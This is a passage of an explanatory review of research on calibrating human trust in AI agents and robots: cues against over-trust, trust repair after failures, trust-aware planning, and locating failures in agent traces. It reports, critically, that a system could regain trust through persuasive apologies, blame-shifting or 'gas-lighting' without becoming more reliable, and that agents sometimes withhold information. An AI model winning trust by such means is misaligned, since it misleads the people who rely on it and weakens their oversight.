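When trust changes slowly on average, there can be several different problems behind it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the 7,200 belief reports from their experiment. After 67.3% of the results, the reported belief didn't change, and only 23.6% of reports moved by five points or more. Among the reports that did change, the size of the update was 0.95 of what Bayes' rule required, against 0.49 overall. So people usually left their report unchanged, and when they changed it, they moved it by roughly the right amount on average, rather than updating half as far as they should each time.

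Participants were more likely to change their reports when a result was more surprising, and less likely when their belief was already high. Those who never changed their report had seen results as surprising as everyone else's. At the end of a task, their reports were on average 29.5 points from the assistant's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 for the others.

Biswas and colleagues stress that a person's belief may have changed even if their report hasn't. People may round their answers, tire of the question or ignore small changes. Suppose the invoice analyst pools results perfectly but reports to the nearest 5%. They would report 95% until their estimate fell below 92.5%, which takes about 22 scans. Rounding also makes reported changes look larger, because several small updates appear as one jump. The figure of 0.95 may therefore be too favourable to the people whose reports moved.

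The reanalysis distinguishes three failures: what people report doesn't change after feedback, changes too little, or changes while their reliance stays the same. The analyst's colleague could tell these apart by asking two questions and looking at the work. Before the scans begin and again after the first 20, the colleague asks the analyst how many of the next 20 scans the agent will get right, and how many the analyst would get right. Suppose the analyst answers 18 for themselves both times.

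| Forecast for the agent, before and after | Who reads the next batch | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 19, then 19 | Agent | The feedback hasn't changed the reported belief |
| 20, then 19 | Agent | The belief has moved too little |
| 19, then 14 | Agent | The belief has moved but reliance hasn't |
| 19, then 14 | Analyst | None |

Each problem needs a different response. Biswas and colleagues suggest running totals or a prompt to reflect when feedback doesn't change people's beliefs, and a clearer link from belief to decision when beliefs change but reliance doesn't. They didn't test these remedies. In the third row, the analyst may also have a good reason to keep relying on the agent, such as a deadline that leaves no time to read scans by hand. In that case, showing them more evidence of the agent's errors wouldn't help.

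### A cue when behaviour shows over-trust

A system can also respond to what a person does, without asking what they believe. Okamura and Yamada propose that the system show a prompt, which they call a trust calibration cue, when a person's reliance appears not to match the system's reliability. The cue is meant to interrupt over-trust, which they argue sustains itself because people need new evidence to change their minds but won't get it until they change what they are doing.

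They tested it online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose "Auto", which left the inspection to the drone, or "Manual", which showed them a photograph to judge for themselves. The instructions said that people got about 75% right by hand and that the drone was very reliable but could vary with the weather. For the first six checkpoints, the weather was fine and the drone was 90% reliable. Then a thunderstorm began, the view darkened and reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen gauge showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

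The detection rule looked at three checkpoints at a time. The program marked a checkpoint as over-trust if the participant chose "Auto" when a person would do better. It showed a cue if the current checkpoint was marked and at least one of the previous two was as well, so a single choice wasn't enough to trigger it. The cue appeared just after the participant pressed "Auto". Each group received one of four kinds, and a fifth group received none:

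- a red warning triangle
- a tone falling from 400 to 250 hertz
- a text balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea"
- an animated drone with cartoon eyes

The results cover the six checkpoints in fine weather and six during the storm, starting once the three-checkpoint window had filled. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the inspections distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, and a value of zero means they did no better than chance.

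| Cue | Participants | Manual, fine weather | Manual, storm | Sensitivity, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Text | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Animated drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

All four groups with cues switched to manual significantly more often in the storm than in fine weather, but the group without cues did not. Only the text cue produced significantly higher sensitivity than no cue. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the text group scored highest.

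The accuracy figures are close to what the switching alone would produce. In the storm, participants got 86% of inspections right by hand, while the drone was right half the time. Someone who does 63% of inspections by hand and leaves the rest to the drone should get about 73% right, and someone who does 22% by hand should get about 58%. The text cue therefore recovered nearly half of the accuracy people were losing by relying on the drone, but the text group still left more than a third of the inspections to it.

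Okamura and Yamada suggest that the text worked best because it was the only cue to mention the participant's choice. The other cues signalled a problem without indicating what to do about it. The tone was also played over thunder and the noise of the drone. They tentatively recommend that a cue be noticeable and point to the next possible action. But the experiment tested only one example of each kind of cue, so it can't separate the effect of using words from the effect of these particular words.

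The experiment also leaves open whether the cue changed trust. Telling people that a choice might be bad is close to telling them to make the other choice, and they can do that without revising their view of the drone. The researchers didn't compare participants' predictions of the drone's success before and after a cue, or restore the good weather to see whether people would return to the drone once relying on it was justified again.

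### Why the reliability gauge failed

The participants without cues could see a gauge showing the drone's lower reliability and hear the storm that caused it, yet they barely changed what they did. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, by contrast, benefited from a continuous display of their system's confidence. Okamura and Yamada think their participants noticed the gauge but didn't work out what it meant for their choices, and that they might have in a longer experiment. Participants who got a cue straight after a choice didn't have to work this out for themselves.

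Participants also had little other evidence that the drone was failing. When they chose "Auto", they saw the drone's answer and the photograph, but the program never told them whether it was right. The pilots had more training and faster feedback, either of which could explain the difference between the two studies.

Time pressure probably explains only part of this result. Participants had 8.5 minutes to inspect 22 checkpoints, and an automatic inspection was about five seconds faster than a manual one. But by the researchers' estimates of how long each step took, participants still had time to inspect about 14 of the 22 by hand. The sample is a larger concern, because 78 of the 194 participants flew the drone off the route and failed to finish enough of the task, and the remaining groups were small and uneven.

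### The method must know which partner is better

To classify a choice as over-trust, the program needs information on whether the person or the system would do better on that task. In the experiment, the researchers set the drone's reliability. They expected people to do better than the drone on dark and foggy photographs, and they did.

At batch 21, the invoice pair doesn't yet know how reliable the agent is on scans. If the agent reports 97% confidence for scans and the program treats that as the agent's reliability, the program will rate the agent above the analyst and show no cue, so the method would fail when the analyst most needs it. Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating the system's reliability from its sensors and algorithms, and the person's from trial runs. For the invoices, checking the first 20 scans provides the missing estimate, and the rule can then be applied.

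The person may also have reasons to delegate other than accuracy. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the person's chance of success by a factor γ, which is below 1 when the person would rather not do the task by hand. If the analyst's chance of success is 90% and the agent's is 70%, relying on the agent for scans counts as reasonable whenever γ is below 0.78. This prevents needless warnings to an analyst who is busy with something more important. But somebody has to choose γ, and a value set too low would prevent the cue from ever appearing.

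Knowing who is better still doesn't settle when to show a cue. Some later models predict how a person's trust or behaviour will develop, which would allow a system to save its cues for cases where they are likely to matter. As with messages and questions, a cue is worth showing when:

chance that it changes the choice × benefit of the change > cost of the interruption

If the analyst takes back a batch of ten scans, they prevent two errors on average. At 40 minutes per undetected error, that saves 80 minutes in exchange for ten minutes of manual work. A one-minute cue is therefore worth giving even if it has only a 2% chance of changing the analyst's mind. On digital files the benefit is negative, because the agent does better there. If a model such as Guo and Yang's predicts that the analyst's trust in the agent on scans has already fallen well below 90%, another cue about over-trust would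 probably change nothing.

The calculation makes cues look almost free, but it leaves out the way people stop noticing messages they see too often.

### The CRiDiT testbed

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, published in September, put measurement, detection and response together in a working chatbot. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. The program kept two scores between 0 and 1. The score for human trust came mainly from whether the person accepted each answer, with a smaller contribution from ratings. The score for the system's trustworthiness changed when a hidden researcher marked something as evidence for or against it. The program then calculated:

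gap = human trust − system trustworthiness

A gap above a set threshold counted as over-trust, and a gap equally far below zero counted as under-trust. In either case, the person saw a fixed warning. The over-trust warning read, "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

The researchers recorded 25 occasions when the system got worse, usually because they had inserted a fault, and the human trust score didn't change after 16 of them. When the over-trust warning appeared without any further intervention, the score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Like the successful cue in the drone experiment, the warning was verbal, but it didn't refer to a particular choice. It was also one of many interventions, since the gap required some response on 103 of the 144 steps. Either could explain why people ignored the warning, and so could the different tasks and the very small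 sample.

Much of what the program counted as miscalibration came from its own settings. It took its opening score for the system, 0.925, from a general knowledge benchmark. Participants' opening trust averaged 0.658, so every session began in "under-trust". Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, but those tasks triggered the fewest responses because the gaps between trust and the system's score were smaller.

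Corrections to the chatbot's answers narrowed the over-trust gap on all six occasions, but they did so by raising the system's score, because the hidden researcher marked each correction as good evidence. Human trust also rose on three of the six. A narrower gap can therefore mean that the program's score for the system has risen while the person's trust has stayed the same or even grown.

Ding and colleagues don't claim that any of their interventions worked. The hidden researchers chose when to intervene, often just after trust had fallen, and participants could see the scores while giving the ratings that fed into them. The researchers present the testbed as a way to find design faults, and two of their recommendations apply to the invoices. The first is to base the system's opening score on the task, or leave it blank until there is evidence. For scans, that means no score until the analyst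 has checked the first 20. The second is to keep the evidence behind each score. A gap of 0.25 at batch 23 could mean that the analyst has failed to notice the scans or that the program is still using an accuracy figure from the digital files, and a record of which results went into each score would show which.

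## Repairing trust after a failure

Suppose the agent is drafting entries for the scans in batch 31, and the analyst, who is short of time, checks only two drafts per batch. Both drafts checked in this batch are wrong, so the analyst checks the other eight and finds that seven of the ten have wrong totals. If the analyst now gives up on the agent, they lose an agent that reads digital files well, but if they accept an apology and go back to checking two drafts per batch, they will let more errors through.

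### How much trust to restore

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as an act by an autonomous system that is meant to raise a person's trust again after the system did something that lowered it. The definition doesn't mention reliability, so a persuasive apology counts as repair even if the system makes the same mistake again.

Calibrated trust should match the system's reliability after the failure and any fix. Suppose an analyst expected an agent to get 95% of scans right, but it was getting 70% right, and a new check raises that to 85%. The analyst should then expect 85%, ten points less than before the failure. If the errors had cut the analyst's estimate to 40%, it should rise to 85% and no further.

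A failure can also damage trust in unrelated work. De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, describe an experiment in which people supervised four drones that identified targets in images. In one condition, one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Participants who knew these figures checked the faulty drone most, but they also checked the perfect drones more often than people whose four drones were all perfect did. The process-control experiments that Lee and See reviewed found no such spillover between independent controllers, so it doesn't always happen. If it happens here, the analyst will waste time checking next month's digital files because of errors on scans.

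### What the agent can say or do

| Response | What the agent might write | What it tells the analyst about the next scans |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | "I am sorry about the wrong totals." | Nothing |
| Explanation | "On this supplier's form, I entered the subtotal before tax." | Which scans are at risk |
| Denial | "The entries match the files I received." | Where else to look, if it is true |
| Promise | "This will not happen again." | Nothing until the next batch |
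| Visible change | "Totals that don't equal the line items plus tax now appear in red." | Something the analyst can test |

Researchers have used the word "apology" for messages with various combinations of regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Two experiments on apologies may therefore have tested quite different messages.

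Findings conflict on which responses best restore trust after a failure. According to the literature summary in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies in which a robot takes the blame can restore more trust than denial, and denial sometimes does worse than saying nothing. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation blamed external factors. An excuse may work when people find it believable, whether or not it is true.

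How well trust recovers also depends on the kind of failure. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored people's belief in a partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while explaining a deliberate choice restored only their belief in its ability. An explanation would therefore probably repair less trust if an agent had skipped a check to save time than if it had misread a form. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports that users of chatbots built on language models broadly preferred apologies with an explanation, but disagreed about what was appropriate when the chatbot had made something up. Their preferences don't show which kind of apology leads to better decisions.

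None of these experiments isolated the effect of a visible change in how a system works. One long explanation in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) came close. In it, a delivery robot attributed its error to a smudge on its cameras and reported that a staff member had cleaned the lens. But the message also promised that the error wouldn't recur, and the person had no other evidence of the cleaning.

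### An apology to civilians and soldiers

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) describes an online experiment run with both 64 civilians and 65 military personnel. Participants watched first-person videos of two house searches, each with a different drone that scouted ahead and gave advice on three floors. On the second floor, the drone reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then met a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. The drone then told half of the participants which sensor had failed and apologized, but said nothing to the other half. One of each participant's two drones also gave its certainty with its advice, as a percentage such as 70%.

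Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale at three moments:

| Mean trust | Civilians | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| Just after the error | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| After the third piece of advice | 3.29 | 3.43 |

Civilians' trust rose by 0.80 points after an apology and by 0.34 without one, but it stayed below its starting level even with an apology. The apology accounted for about 8% of the variation in how far their trust recovered (η² = 0.077). Among the soldiers, the apology had no significant effect (p = .174). Some of them said afterwards that "I was wrong" is normal in the military but "I am sorry" is not.

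That explanation is plausible but untested. Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't prove that the groups differ. The soldiers were also all men. The apology always contained both an explanation and regret, so the experiment can't show which part helped the civilians.

Civilians trusted both drones about equally at first, but just after the error, before any apology, their trust was 0.43 points higher in the drone that gave percentages. The soldiers trusted that drone slightly more over the whole search, though the percentages didn't significantly reduce the drop in their trust after the error. A warning in advance may therefore preserve some of the trust that an apology is expected to restore.

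### After the second and third failure

The civilians' result was better than is typical. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared trust repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

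Repeated mistakes make trust even harder to repair. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore people's belief that the robot was trustworthy. Robert took this as support for "three strikes and you're out". But full recovery is an odd standard here, because people ought to trust a robot less after it has failed three times. Esterwood has the more serious worry that a robot that does improve may never get the chance to show it. He advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to win back trust.

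*Robot Broken Promise?* found that a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that gave a general apology. An agent that gets 70% of scans right and promises a batch of ten without errors will break that promise about 97% of the time, if its errors are independent.

A robot can also compensate for the damage. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compares compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence after moral and performance failures, and recommends compensation. For the invoices, the agent could correct the seven totals and search its earlier entries for the same error. These corrections are useful, but they don't make the next scan more likely to be right.

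### Lowering expectations on purpose

De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, treat a single error as one event in a longer relationship. Their central idea is "relationship equity", the running total of positive and negative acts between two partners, which predicts how much goodwill they have towards each other. A surplus can help partners get through a failure, but if they have a deficit, even a small failure can damage their trust. The theory also predicts that partners with little equity will use more formal agreements, such as rules about who checks what. Relationship equity draws on research into couples, which found that relationships do well while positive behaviour outweighs negative.

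The theory has each partner try to foresee when it will disappoint the other. That gives four cases:

| | The scans go wrong | The scans go right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent warned of trouble | Hit: the agent refers back to its warning | False alarm: the agent may look worse than it is |
| The agent gave no warning | Miss: repair matters most | Correct rejection: nothing more to do |

Trust can also be too high after a good result. De Visser and colleagues call the remedy "trust dampening", which means lowering expectations after a lucky success or an unnoticed mistake. The system can point out its limits, show its past record or show what a failure looks like.

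In the invoice job, an agent with 70% accuracy on scans still has about a 44% chance of getting all ten right by luck in at least one of the 20 batches. If that happens in batch 24, the analyst may conclude that the agent has learned to read scans. A dampening message would be: "All ten were right this time, but I read scans the same way as before. I still expect to make about three errors in the next ten."

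The theory consists of propositions for others to test, and it deliberately leaves open how to measure trust. Relationship equity is also hard to reconcile with calibration. If 190 correct digital invoices make the analyst more forgiving of misread scans, the effect is the same as pooling the results for both into one estimate. A good record is a reason to fix the agent's work on scans instead of abandoning it, but not to check fewer scans.

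### Trust won by words alone

If an apology can raise trust, a system can use one to do so without becoming more reliable. In the house search, the civilians' trust in the drone rose after the apology, although they had no evidence that the drone had improved. They gave their last rating before they learned whether the third piece of advice was right. The apology blamed a faulty sensor and didn't mention a repair, which was, if anything, a reason for continued caution.

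De Visser and colleagues' list of ways to repair trust makes the danger clearer. It includes apology and explanation, but also blaming somebody else, playing down the error and "gas-lighting", which means asserting that no error occurred. The list describes what a system could do and doesn't rank the methods by honesty.

Kox and colleagues say that maximum trust is not the goal, and that people may trust an agent for human-like qualities they only imagine it has. They defend trust repair on the grounds that people often expect machines to be almost infallible and so lose too much trust after an error. An apology can then raise trust back towards the right level. De Visser and colleagues think a system should also dampen trust as readily as it repairs it.

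Both replies depend on the system knowing whether the person trusts it too much or too little. After batch 31, the agent would have to know its own accuracy on scans and estimate the accuracy the analyst expects, and neither is easy. The small average effect in the meta-analysis suggests that a misjudged message would do little harm on average, but some people may be affected more. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that people who were generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies, and some of them may already trust too much. The safest message makes claims that the analyst can check and lets the analyst decide how much trust they justify.

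### Trust that is good enough for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that repair after each error is only one part of a larger job. Trust can slip without any identifiable mistake, for example when a robot stops responding. A task can also come to need more trust although the robot hasn't changed, as when a search robot has to choose between its mission and helping a civilian. They propose "satisficing" trust, which means keeping it good enough for the task at hand. A team can do this by:

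- raising trust through repair or better information
- dampening trust when the robot is becoming a poor match for the task
- lowering the trust that the task requires, by giving the robot less autonomy

The third option is the most useful after batch 31. By the earlier calculation, leaving scans unchecked makes sense only if the agent gets at least 95% of them right. An agent with 70% accuracy falls short of that, whatever message it sends. But if the analyst checks every draft, they can trust the agent far less and still use its help.

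"Good enough" needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. In symbols, the pair want:

trust the task requires ≤ trust the person has ≤ reliability of the system

If the requirement exceeds the reliability, no level of trust satisfies both conditions, so the team has to change the task or improve the system. If the reliability exceeds the requirement by some margin, small mismatches between trust and reliability don't matter. For example, an analyst who thinks a 97% reliable agent is 96% reliable needs no correcting message. Webb and Hunt's provision for dampening implies the upper limit, though they don't state the condition this way.

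Their framework is an outline that nobody has tested as a whole. It relies on estimating trust during the work from signs such as delegation, gaze and movement. In the 22-person study they describe, changes in trust correlated with how closely people and robots synchronised their movements. An invoice agent could estimate trust only from the analyst's checks and corrections.

### Expected plans first, cheaper plans later

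A system can also build trust through its choice of plans. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) models a robot that performs a series of tasks while a person decides each time whether to watch. The robot's most efficient plan may seem strange to the person, who has a different picture of the task. A plan the person expects is less efficient, because the robot must either take a longer route or explain its plan first.

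The model divides trust into levels. At each level, the person watches with some probability m, which falls as trust grows. The robot's choice then affects trust as follows:

- After an expected plan, trust rises one level.
- After an unexpected plan that nobody watched, trust also rises, because the person sees only that the robot reached the goal.
- After an unexpected plan that the person watched, trust stays the same or falls. A fall is more likely the stranger the plan looks.

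A person who watches a strange plan may also stop it, so its expected cost is:

(1 − m) × cost if unwatched + m × cost if watched and stopped

Suppose that after batch 31 the analyst expects the agent to take the remaining scans in order, which needs 10 minutes of computing per stretch of work. Grouping them by supplier needs only 6, but an analyst who sees batch 38 open before batch 32 may stop the agent, which brings the total to 20 minutes. If m is the chance that this happens, grouping takes less time on average when 6(1 − m) + 20m < 10, or when m is below about 29%. The robot in the model also counts the later effects of lost trust, so m must be lower still before it departs from the expected plan. Under most settings the researchers tried, the best policy was to use the expected plan at every level of trust except the highest, and to use the most efficient plan at that level.

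In a test of this policy, 79 students each supervised a robot on a grid map for ten rounds. The students saw a different map from the robot's, so its shortest route looked wrong to them. They could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, but they lost points if an unwatched robot failed. Mean trust in the last round, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 with the trust-aware policy, 0.55 when the robot chose between the plans at random, and 0.39 when it always took the lowest-cost plan. Under the trust-aware policy, trust rose by 0.84 standard deviations between the first round and the last. Trust rose somewhat faster when the robot always took the expected plan, but the difference was not significant. The combined cost of that robot's plans and of people's watching was significantly higher (p < .00001).

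These results exclude everyone who watched three rounds or fewer. The reported statistics imply that only 52 of the 79 students remained. People who trust a robot stop watching it, so the exclusion may have removed some of the students whose trust grew fastest.

The model also assumes that the robot understands its task correctly, in which case nothing is lost when the person stops watching. Zahedi and Sreedharan warn that a robot that may be wrong should not aim for complete trust, and suggest adding a heavy penalty for failures that nobody observes. The same caution applies to the invoice agent, because a finished batch of scans looks the same whether or not the totals are right. The analyst shouldn't trust the agent more merely because it finished. The method is suitable for choosing the order of the work, where a surprising choice is harmless, but not for deciding how carefully to read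 a scan.

### After the failed batch

Suppose the record of the work shows that the agent entered subtotals on one supplier's form. Its report could read:

"Seven of the ten totals in batch 31 were wrong because I entered the subtotal before tax. Twelve earlier scans from this supplier may have the same error, and I have marked them for checking. From batch 32, any total that doesn't equal the line items plus tax will appear in red. This will not catch wrong dates. I recommend checking every scan for now."

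In the message, the agent admits the error, explains it and describes a change, but makes no promise. A brief "sorry" would do no harm if the analyst is used to it. The analyst can test the change immediately by rerunning batch 31 and checking whether all seven totals turn red. If they do, the new check catches a known error, but the agent may still misread other forms.

Nor should the analyst be reassured by one good batch:

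| Agent's real accuracy on scans | Chance that 10 in a row are right | Chance that 59 in a row are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | Almost zero |
| 85% | 20% | Below 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 55% |

An agent that has improved only to 85% would still produce a clean batch one time in five. To rule out an accuracy of 95% or less with the usual 5% risk of being wrong, the analyst needs 59 correct scans in a row, assuming that errors are independent. If one scan is wrong, the analyst needs 93 scans in total, with no other errors.

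Only 90 scans remain after batch 31. Checking them all takes three hours, and stopping after the first 59 would save at most about an hour. The analyst should therefore plan to check them all and treat a clean run as evidence for next month's job, but only if the agent and the kind of scan stay the same.

The earlier check of two drafts per batch was never justified for scans. At 70% accuracy, both drafts are right 49% of the time, so about half of the batches would have looked fine. If the agent earns lighter checking next month, the analyst should write down beforehand what will end it. For example, if one sampled scan is wrong, the analyst checks the whole batch.

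## Using the record of the work to find where it broke down

After batch 31, the agent could identify the scans at risk because the record showed that it had entered subtotals on one supplier's form. Breakdowns between partners are harder to locate than a fault like this in one partner's work. If 12 invoices end up in the wrong accounting period, the analyst may have forgotten to announce the new cut-off date, or the agent may have misread the message or left the old date in its filter. The 12 entries look the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

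Failure attribution means identifying which partner and which step caused a task to fail. The evidence is in the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, actions, tool results and stated reasons in the joint work.

### What the trace has to contain

Agent software commonly records a trace as a tree of "spans". As Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) explain in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, each span is one unit of activity, such as a call to a language model or a tool. Spans cover the agent's side of the work, but not the analyst's phone call with the finance manager or the moment when the analyst reads a message. To diagnose a breakdown in joint work, the pair need a record of both sides:

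| What to record | For the invoices | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| The goal as each partner understood it, with a version number | "Version 2: cut-off 26 March", and the agent's restatement | Misunderstanding and failure to act |
| Changes announced and acknowledged | When the agent reported the scans, and when the analyst replied | A change nobody announced and a message nobody read |
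| Stated confidence | 95% for batch 21 | A missing warning and an ignored one |
| Actions, with the values used | Sorting filter run with 31 March | What the agent did and what it wrote |
| Results | The period saved for each draft | Harmful mistakes and harmless ones |
| Approvals and overrides | The analyst approves ten drafts after eight seconds | A considered decision and a quick click |

This list is a proposal for the invented example. If the pair save their five-field change messages, they already have much of the information in the second row. The version numbers matter because an analyst who overwrites the instruction file leaves only the latest date in it, so anyone who opens the file in April can't tell which date applied at batch 20.

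### Why a complete log can be unreadable

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers who built teams of AI agents. To find an error, the developers saved all the agents' messages to one text file and read it afterwards. A single task could produce from 50 to more than 100 messages. The researchers later used two runs in a study, each an attempt to answer one factual question. The runs contained 6,368 and 7,230 words, which take about 25 and 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

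The invoice job would produce a much longer log, with 2,400 entries if the agent records six events per invoice. Reading them at five seconds each would take three hours and 20 minutes. Long traces are also a problem for language models. When Madvil and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 whole traces of coding tasks, 22.6% were too long for the model to process at once.

Someone reading the record needs to find the few entries that matter quickly. Epperson and colleagues' tool, AGDebugger, shows each message as a small block in a column, and clicking a block opens the full message. When the user edits a message and reruns the agents from there, a new column branches off at that point, which keeps the versions separate. *CodeTracer* (2026) provides records of 4,354 coding runs that show where each stage of the work begins and ends, which stage was critical to the failure, and where to find the raw files.

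For the invoices, an index of perhaps 15 lines would be enough. It would list each version of the goal and the plan, each announcement and override, and the first batch of each file type. Every line would link to the raw events, because a summary can be wrong, particularly if the agent under investigation wrote it.

There is some evidence that removing irrelevant detail from a log helps a language model diagnose failures. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filtering the log before diagnosis raised GPT-5's accuracy at identifying the failing step by 13.6 percentage points.

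### Which step counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let τ be a failed run, and let τ(i,t) be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The mistake is decisive when:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

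If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause. The definition also assumes that later actions change to fit the correction and are themselves correct. Taken literally, it would let a trivial early mistake qualify, because the correct later actions could make the run succeed, so annotators still have to judge which mistakes were serious.

Three experts labelled where the work broke down in each failure in Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems of AI agents. They spent 84 hours between them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

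Naagarajan and Streif (2026) use a stricter test in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They replay a run and look for the first action after which the goal can no longer be reached. In one set of simulated customer-service runs, only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such an action. In most of the others, the agent stopped before the task was done.

The two definitions can give different answers for the same log. Suppose the agent saves an invoice dated 28 March under March after the cut-off has moved to 26 March. This error can be decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because correcting it fixes the result, but not under the stricter test, because the analyst can still move the draft. Two people may therefore disagree about the cause because they are using different definitions. Zhang and colleagues' definition is more useful here because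 it identifies what to change next time.

Many failures also have more than one cause. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts marked every error in 148 traces of web research and coding, 841 in total. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because the causes can interact.

Another approach is to sort failures by kind. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a taxonomy called MAST, with 14 kinds of failure, and applied it to 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks. Agreement between annotators was high (κ = 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Four of the kinds concern how agents share information or act on it:

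| Kind of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent's action doesn't match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| The agent fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| The agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| The agent withholds information | 0.8% |

These systems were teams of AI agents, so the shares may not apply to a person working with an agent, since people do things like forget to pass on emails. Annotators may also undercount withheld information, because they have to notice that a message is missing.

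### How well models find the failing step

In the first tests on Who&When, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Scores have since risen, but Naagarajan and Streif show that a method can score well using only a step's position, for example by always naming the first step or always the last. The table compares the better of these two rules with published results, including *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches along the dependencies between steps. Who&When has two parts, one with systems designed by an algorithm and one with a system designed by people.

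| Exact step named | Algorithm-designed systems | Human-designed system |
|---|---|---|
| Best original result, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Best fixed position | 16% (first step) | 12% (last step) |
| FALAT, June 2026 | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Best result in Naagarajan and Streif's audit | 52% | 28% |

On the human-designed system, the best original method did worse than always naming the last step. The 2026 methods clearly beat always naming a step in a fixed position, but on that system they still name the wrong step about 70% of the time.

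Near misses can still be useful to a person searching a log. FALAT came within five steps of the labelled step in up to 53.4% of runs on the human-designed system, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 72.8% for the same margin on other tasks. The margin covers 11 steps, so its value depends on the length of the run. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long runs, draws on sources with median lengths from 51 to 257 steps. A random guess would fall inside the margin about a fifth of the time in a run of 51 steps, but only about 4% of the time in a run of 257. In the same benchmark, the median distance from the original error to the end of the run was between 24 and 186 steps, so a failure can become visible long after the step that caused it.

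On TRAIL, a method must report both the location and the type of each error. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Madvil and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% on the research traces and 1.4% on the coding traces when it read each trace whole. Its scores rose to 61.6% and 63.8%, respectively, when it judged one span at a time within their framework.

That is a large gain, but it needs independent confirmation because Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which develops the framework. Their measure is also the share of reported errors that match a labelled one, so it doesn't penalise missed errors. A separate score that accounts for missed error types was lower on the research traces, at 0.55 out of 1, and was 0.70 on the coding traces.

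Judging spans one at a time also misses some problems. In a run where the agent invented figures from a video, the separate checks found a badly formed tool call but missed the agent's failure to change its approach after repeated errors. A review of the whole run found that failure but missed the bad tool call. For the invoices, checking each batch separately could reveal a wrong total, but not that the agent never announced the scans, because a missing message doesn't belong to any one event.

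The analyst can therefore use a model to suggest which part of the log to read first, but its answer is too unreliable to settle who was at fault. These benchmarks contain only runs by AI agents, so their scores don't measure how well a model can trace a failure to a human partner.

### What people find in a trace, and what they miss

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger with 14 people experienced with language models. Six of them examined two failed runs for 15 minutes each, one with the full tool and one with a version that lacked both the overview and the reset function. They read for about ten of the 15 minutes before editing anything.

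In one run, the agents were supposed to find a baseball statistic. The participants worked out that the browsing agent had misread a table, that the planning agent's instructions were too vague, and that the agents kept answering with a famous player instead of the right one. Participants described the errors equally well with either version of the tool, although five of the six preferred the full version. The researchers had no independent list of errors, so the study can't show how many the participants missed.

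The other eight participants received a summary of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Only two succeeded, so knowing what went wrong was not enough to fix it. The two who succeeded had both edited messages near the start. Others couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference, because agents can respond differently each time they run. Some gave the browsing agent several tasks at once, which it wasn't built to handle.

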